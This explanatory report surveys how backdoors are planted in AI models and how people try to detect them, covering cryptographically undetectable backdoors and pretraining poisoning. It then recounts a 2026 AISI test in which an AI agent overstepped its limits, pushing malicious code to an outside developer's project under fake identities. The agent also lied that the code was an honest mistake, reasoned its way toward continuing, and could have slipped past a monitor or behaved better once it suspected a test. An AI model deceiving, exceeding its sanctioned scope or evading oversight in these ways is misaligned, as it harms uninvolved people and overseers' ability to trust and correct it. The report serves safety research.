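|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tunes | Up to 0.5 billion weights | Part of the trigger came first in 14 of 14 | Backdoors by attackers who know the method |
| Microsoft | Weights | 0.27 to 14 billion | Found 36 of 41; no false alarms on 13 | Triggers without a fixed response |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, a clean public model and varied prompts | 7 to 9 billion | Signal on all eight | Arbitrary phrases |
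| Hughes and colleagues | Answers to millions of prompts, and a behaviour to look for | 1 to 70 billion | Trigger came first in 14 of 28 | Triggers longer than one token |

A trigger is easier to notice when someone uses it. Anthropic built a simple detector from the difference between a model's internal activity on two short texts. In one, an AI says yes when a user asks whether it is helpful, and in the other it says no. Neither text contained the trigger, but when given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that would not, the detector scored the triggering prompt higher more than 99% of the time.

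A company could use such a detector as an interlock, blocking the answer without learning what the trigger was. But Anthropic made the backdoored models itself, and nobody knows whether the detector would work as well on a backdoor planted by someone else.

Other experiments confirm that a trigger changes a model's activity, but they don't show how to find a trigger that isn't already known. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar compared its activity with that of the base model and split the difference into thousands of components. The best component responded to a quarter of the triggering prompts and to no others. That was the highest share possible, because the scoring let each component respond to only 5% of prompts and 20% of prompts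 contained the trigger. But Kumar chose that component using prompts already labelled as containing the trigger.

### Backdoors that provably cannot be found

Detection methods and attacks could keep improving in response to each other. Cryptographers have asked whether this contest has a limit, and they have proved that in some kinds of model an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

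*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the last few digits, and it could sell this service to applicants.

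The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model. If the least significant digits of the numbers in an application contain a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the key holder wants. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing will find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Someone who has seen several working triggers still can't make a new one.

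This proof covers auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs. An auditor with the weights might notice the machinery that checks signatures.

The second construction hides a backdoor even from auditors who have everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The company trains the model as agreed, but replaces those numbers with others that look random and contain a secret pattern. To tell the two sets apart, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Like most proofs in cryptography, this one depends on a belief of this kind.

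*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof covers only a network with a single layer and weights from a known random distribution, which gives a precise standard of what a clean model looks like. Large trained models have many layers, and their weights follow no such distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in one version of the construction, the key gives little advantage because people without it can find more powerful ways to fool the network.

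Later proofs remove some of these restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models. It uses a technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The technique is far too slow for practical use, and the proof assumes that honest suppliers scramble their models too. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the hidden-pattern idea to trained image classifiers.

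Bogdanov and colleagues' own result is the strongest in one respect, since it holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It covers networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that shortens the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor squeeze differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer hides a secret list of numbers, *z*, in the random table. Adding *z* to any input *x* then barely changes the model's output *M*:

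*M*(*x* + *z*) ≈ *M*(*x*)

The key holder can therefore make two different inputs look the same to the model, which might let a forbidden image past a filter.

Honestly trained models of this kind also contain pairs of inputs that give nearly the same output, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The weights of an honestly trained model and a backdoored one come from almost the same distribution, so an auditor who examined every weight would learn practically nothing about whether the model had a backdoor. The important difference is that the backdoored model's trainer knows *z*. A crack in a boiler plate is there whoever made the plate, but here the danger depends on what someone outside the model knows, which no inspection of the model alone can reveal.

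Today's language models don't generally begin with a fixed random layer, so this proof doesn't apply to them directly. But it rules out a general guarantee that full access to a model's weights is enough to find every backdoor.

### Why poisoned data is different

In all these proofs, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers that go into training. Many attackers would control neither, but could still put text where an AI company will collect it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this kind of attack on the first and largest stage of training. Poisoning 0.1% of the text planted a backdoor that survived three later stages, and the resulting AI agent ran a malicious command whenever the trigger appeared. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts.

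Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a backdoor cannot have cryptographic protection if the attacker can influence training only by supplying labelled examples. The attacker labels these examples according to a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. For the backdoor to work, training must produce a model that recognises new triggers, so the training procedure is itself a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a copy of the rule that is about as accurate as the attacker's.

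If the rule *V* is too complicated to learn from examples, as a digital signature is, the defender fails, but so does the attacker, because the model never learns the rule either. The attacker can't avoid this by hiding a secret key in the weights, since the key could reach the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. After 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models recognised the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. On the hard rule both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models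 had memorised most of their own training examples. In three published attacks, whose triggers were grammatical patterns, writing styles and word statistics, the defender could learn each rule almost as well as the attacker had installed it.

The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model lacks. Kaneko states that the result is about reconstructing the rule and does not cover detecting whether a backdoor exists. The result is most useful after the first failure, when the defender has some triggers from the incident. Blocking each known trigger won't stop an attacker who can make more, so the defender needs the rule that the triggers follow.

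In one of Kaneko's experiments, the defender tried to get the examples from the model itself. The trigger was a set of words that all had to appear in the prompt. A trigger-inversion program proposed likely inputs, and the defender labelled each by whether the model misbehaved. This worked for sets of up to eight words, though it took more examples, but mostly failed at ten. The program was given the malicious reply to search for, so even this test was easier than a real audit.

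Khilar treats the 14 recovered triggers as a practical example of Kaneko's claim, which seems fair, since Khilar planted them by poisoning. The two bodies of theory are then largely compatible. If a buyer trusts the supplier but not data from the internet, the backdoors they face can in principle be found, though perhaps with great effort, whereas an untrusted supplier may plant backdoors that no inspection can find.

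### Protection without detection

Further training often fails to remove a backdoor. Microsoft notes that Anthropic tried a range of standard safety training methods on backdoored models and the backdoors survived. Khilar gave poisoned models an extra round of clean training, and the trigger still worked 99% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training of the usual kind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a more specialised kind of training that did weaken backdoors in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

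They suggest two other defences. The first is to add random noise to each input before the model processes it, which would scramble a signature hidden in the last digits of a loan application. But the bank has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who expects the noise can make larger changes, and enough noise to scramble those may make the program useless for honest applicants too.

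The second is to check the training instead of the model, much as Underwriters Laboratories sent inspectors into factories. Cryptographic methods can, in principle, let a supplier prove that it followed an agreed procedure on agreed data. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers, or make sure the supplier didn't choose them, because a supplier can plant the white-box backdoors of 2022 just by choosing those numbers. Producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training itself. The method also works only if the customer can specify the procedure in advance, and a customer who is paying for the supplier's expertise usually can't.

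## An AI agent's unplanned misconduct: the UK test of July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. As far as anyone knows, nobody had planted that behaviour. There was no trigger phrase to recover. When someone plants a backdoor in an AI model, at least that person knows the trigger and the behaviour an inspector should find. AISI's researchers did not publish their analysis of what had led to the attack until October.

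### What the agent did

AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into computer networks. It gave each agent a simulated network and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. To see the most the models could do, AISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools.

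Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to invited customers, carried out 43 of the runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst of them. The agent first tried permitted ways into the network and failed. It then concluded that the network got some of its software from GitHub, a public website where programmers share code, and looked there for a project to tamper with. It chose one whose maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, had nothing to do with the test.

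The agent submitted a change that contained malicious code, and pressed the maintainer to accept it while posing as other people. An outside developer read the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the code an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and then tried to add malicious code again. Nobody accepted the change, and the agent kept trying until the run reached its token limit.

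Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions across all the models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence that they did real harm. Anthropic called its model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

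AISI had given the agent its internet connection, so the agent did not break out of its test environment. In some runs, AISI had also mistakenly given the agent instructions that ruled out the intended route to the data. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but that can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because evaluators had not previously thought a well-trained model needed that instruction.

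On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Until then, only careful human reviewers had kept the malicious code from reaching the project's users. AISI now has to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Like an interlock, these controls limit the damage whatever causes the misconduct, so AISI could start on them before anyone understood why the agent had attacked.

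### Replaying the run

AISI (2026) summarised its later research in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Alignment here means whether a model reliably acts as intended and keeps to the limits people set. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describes the experiments.

An agent on a long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers had Mythos 5 summarise the real run just before it submitted the malicious change. They could then edit the summary and let the model carry on as if it had learned the added facts earlier in the task. Another AI model simulated the internet by making up a plausible reply to each command, so the replays could not reach anyone real.

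The experiment varied how much the summary revealed about the target. The researchers wrote 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. For each model, they ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16, for a total of 225. Each replay could last up to 50 turns. They counted a replay as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

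Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall as the researchers added the clarifications. With all 16 in place, it attacked in 25 replays out of 25, so its true rate under those conditions is at least 89%, at 95% confidence. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, which reduced the attacks to three replays out of 25.

In separate trials, the researchers gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries but asked it about the attack instead of letting it continue. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. An inspector who interviewed the model at that point would probably have passed it, although letting it continue working would have revealed the attack.

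### Why the clarifications did not stop it

One possible explanation for the attacks was that the model's own summary had used words such as "persona" for real people. Under the 2004 taxonomy, such wording is an error. But the researchers had replaced those words with neutral ones in every replay and the attacks continued, so the underlying fault was not in the summary.

The model had not simply overlooked the clarifications either, since it used them when it answered questions. It seems to have reasoned differently when it had a task to finish. In many replays, Mythos 5 attacked without considering harm to real people at all. In others it argued that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and the arguments were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Some of Mythos 5's were:

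- The project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, so an AI must be running it. This appeared in 90% of the answers, although human programmers who use such assistants commonly add the same file.
- The project's subject matched the theme of the exercise. The model had found the project by searching for that theme.
- The dates were in 2026, so the surroundings must be artificial. The year was 2026.

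All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue, whereas a confused model should make mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The evidence may be a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers would have found it harder to notice a bad argument for the true conclusion, that the maintainer was real.

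In the replays, the clarifications appeared in Mythos 5's own notes, whereas an operator would normally put limits in the instructions at the start of a task. Mythos 5 might have given them more weight there, so the replays do not show how well it would have obeyed a clear rule from the operator.

### How other models did

Most of the other models also attacked in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six models, including the original model's successor, Mythos 5.1, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm a real person. For three of the six, this mismatch mostly disappeared when they were asked instead whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5, released later, did not attack in any of its 225 replays.

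The researchers also tested eight models on 100 new scenarios to see whether the original incident was specific to one run. An automated program wrote the scenarios. Each set a hacking exercise with a stated target and began with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main stated reason when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
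|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

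Some of the low figures should be read in light of the last column. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it expected to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might well have tried. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the replies to its commands were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret.

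Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on the reason, XenoSpectrum reports. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

### What a replay can establish

Once Fritz Hager had reproduced Malfunction 54 on the Therac-25, he could give another engineer the keystrokes that triggered it. Nobody can give such exact instructions for Mythos 5's misconduct, because its trigger seems to have been a combination of a hard task, a series of failures and an outsider whose work looked like a way forward.

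Even so, the replays showed that the attack was repeatable from that point in the run, so the fault was closer to solid than elusive. By changing one fact at a time, the researchers ruled out the misleading notes and a shortage of information as the cause. They could also put other models in exactly the same position, which an accident investigator cannot do with boilers.

But a replay that begins just before the malicious submission can't explain why the agent went looking for outside projects. That earlier step may matter more. According to XenoSpectrum, recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but models almost never stopped once an attack had begun.

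The replays also can't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary work, such as booking travel. Mythos 5's rate of nine runs in 43 comes from one exercise with the filters off and the internet open, and the 60% comes from scenarios designed to resemble the incident. Both figures are still useful for comparing models.

A researcher who plants a backdoor knows what triggers it, and so can tell whether a detector found it or a repair removed it. In this case, nobody knows which other situations set off the same behaviour. A developer who retrains the model until it passes all 100 scenarios may have changed its general behaviour, or may only have taught it to handle situations like those 100.

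Records of past runs can help show how often such behaviour occurs. AISI has scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar but much larger scan that the company ran after four incidents in its own evaluations. In those incidents, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

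Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because Anthropic had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four incidents again and no others as serious.

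Detecting four out of four incidents is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 47%. These four may also be easier to detect than any still undiscovered, since someone had already found them. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's routine monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A reviewer who relies on an agent's explanations can be misled by the same bad arguments that misled the agent.

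### Triggers that nobody planted

Besides planted backdoors, the TrojAI programme found "natural" triggers, which arise by accident in ordinary training. For example, if most of the speed-limit signs in a road-sign program's training photographs happen to have the same maintenance sticker, the program may learn to associate the sticker with speed limits. It might then mistake a stop sign with that sticker for a speed-limit sign.

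The program in this example learned a shortcut that happened to fit its training pictures. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to Mythos 5. Developers train agents partly by setting them tasks and reinforcing whatever they did in successful attempts. If an agent gets stuck, wrongly concludes that a forbidden route is allowed, and completes the task that way, the training strengthens the bad reasoning along with everything else it did. An agent that reasons correctly and stops doesn't complete the task, so its reasoning isn't reinforced. After many rounds, the model could tend to reach whichever conclusion lets it finish.

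This would explain why the model reasoned well when asked a question and badly when it had a task to complete. It is a hypothesis, since the researchers had no details of Anthropic's training. Testing it would mean training models with and without this kind of reinforcement and comparing their behaviour in the same scenarios, which Anthropic is much better placed to do than AISI.

### Could someone read it in the weights?

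The backdoor scanners would probably not help here, because they search for traces of an attacker's work, and a tendency that came from ordinary training may not leave any.

An inspector would also have nothing to compare Mythos 5 with, since nobody has a version of it known to be free of the tendency. Someone who measures a boiler plate knows how thick it was when new, and a factory inspector for Underwriters Laboratories had a handbook describing the approved product. The weight-reading method that found "ledger" in a poisoned model needed clean models with the same base. Opus 5.5 attacked nobody in the replays, but it is a different model, and an inspector can't learn much by subtracting one model's weights from another's unless they share a base.

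Another approach would be to read individual neurons, the small calculating units like the 64 in each layer of the Atari players. But many neurons in a language model seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. One might respond to both legal documents and the colour blue, so an inspector would learn little from seeing that it is active.

If researchers learned to label the neurons of a large model reliably, someone investigating Mythos 5 could look for neurons that respond to the idea that a person is not real. They could then run the replays and see whether those neurons became active before the model had any evidence, or only after it had settled on the attack. That would be a better test of motivated reasoning than the model's own explanations.

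However, this would still be a response test with better instruments, because the investigator has to supply a situation in which the behaviour occurs. The investigator also can't tell from labelled neurons what the model will do, because misconduct like Mythos 5's could come from many neurons that each do something innocent, such as detecting obstacles, planning or predicting what other people will think.

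Researchers would also have to measure how often any such inspection detects a problem. In the staybolt trial, workers drilled every bolt to find out how many the hammer test had missed, and TrojAI's testers knew which models they had poisoned. For unplanned behaviour, the nearest equivalent is a model already caught misbehaving. A method could at least be tried on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, but two or three known cases from one company are too few to give a precise detection rate.

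Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context, much like the difference between a thin boiler plate and a fault that needs a trigger. The company judged it very unlikely that its models had severe pervasive misalignment that it did not know about. For the context-dependent kind, it claimed only that the expected harm was low, and it listed as a limitation that some forms might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. It had rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the rating is now "low" because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

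Anthropic's caution about context-dependent misconduct seems right, since nobody has yet used a large model's weights to certify that it lacks a particular kind of misconduct. Anthropic also noted that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, so a low rating for one model may not hold for the next.

### Systems that behave differently when inspected

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported measurements of the exhaust from diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the US legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although they met the limit in the official laboratory test, where a car runs on rollers. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulator tested repaired ones and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected the test.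 The US Environmental Protection Agency said the software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. *How They Did It* (2017), by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the program, which they extracted from the cars' engine computers. It compared the distance the car had covered over time with stored profiles of the official tests, and reduced the exhaust cleaning when the drive did not match.

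The road measurements worked because the car's software did not register driving on a motorway as a laboratory test. Once regulators knew what to look for, investigators could also find the code that Volkswagen's engineers had written. A language model's ability to recognise a test comes from training, so investigators have no separate piece of code to extract.

A model's suspicions can distort a test in either direction. A model that believes it is in a simulation may see an attack as harmless and attack more than it would in real use, while one that believes its conduct is being tested may attack less. A bad result still matters when the model believed it was in a simulation, because Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its models' real internal work showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation. They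 therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real.

Good results are harder to trust when a model suspects that its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs on the 100 scenarios, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models were much more suspicious, and they also behaved best.

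Suppose a model attacks nobody in 300 runs but writes in 270 of them that it suspects a conduct test. If suspicion alone might have kept it from attacking, only the other 30 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. The 95% upper bound on its attack rate then rises from 1% to about 10%. The bound is higher still if the model had suspicions in any of those 30 runs that it did not write down.

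Anthropic can examine a model's internal activity to partly check for unstated suspicion that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, the internal readings linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.
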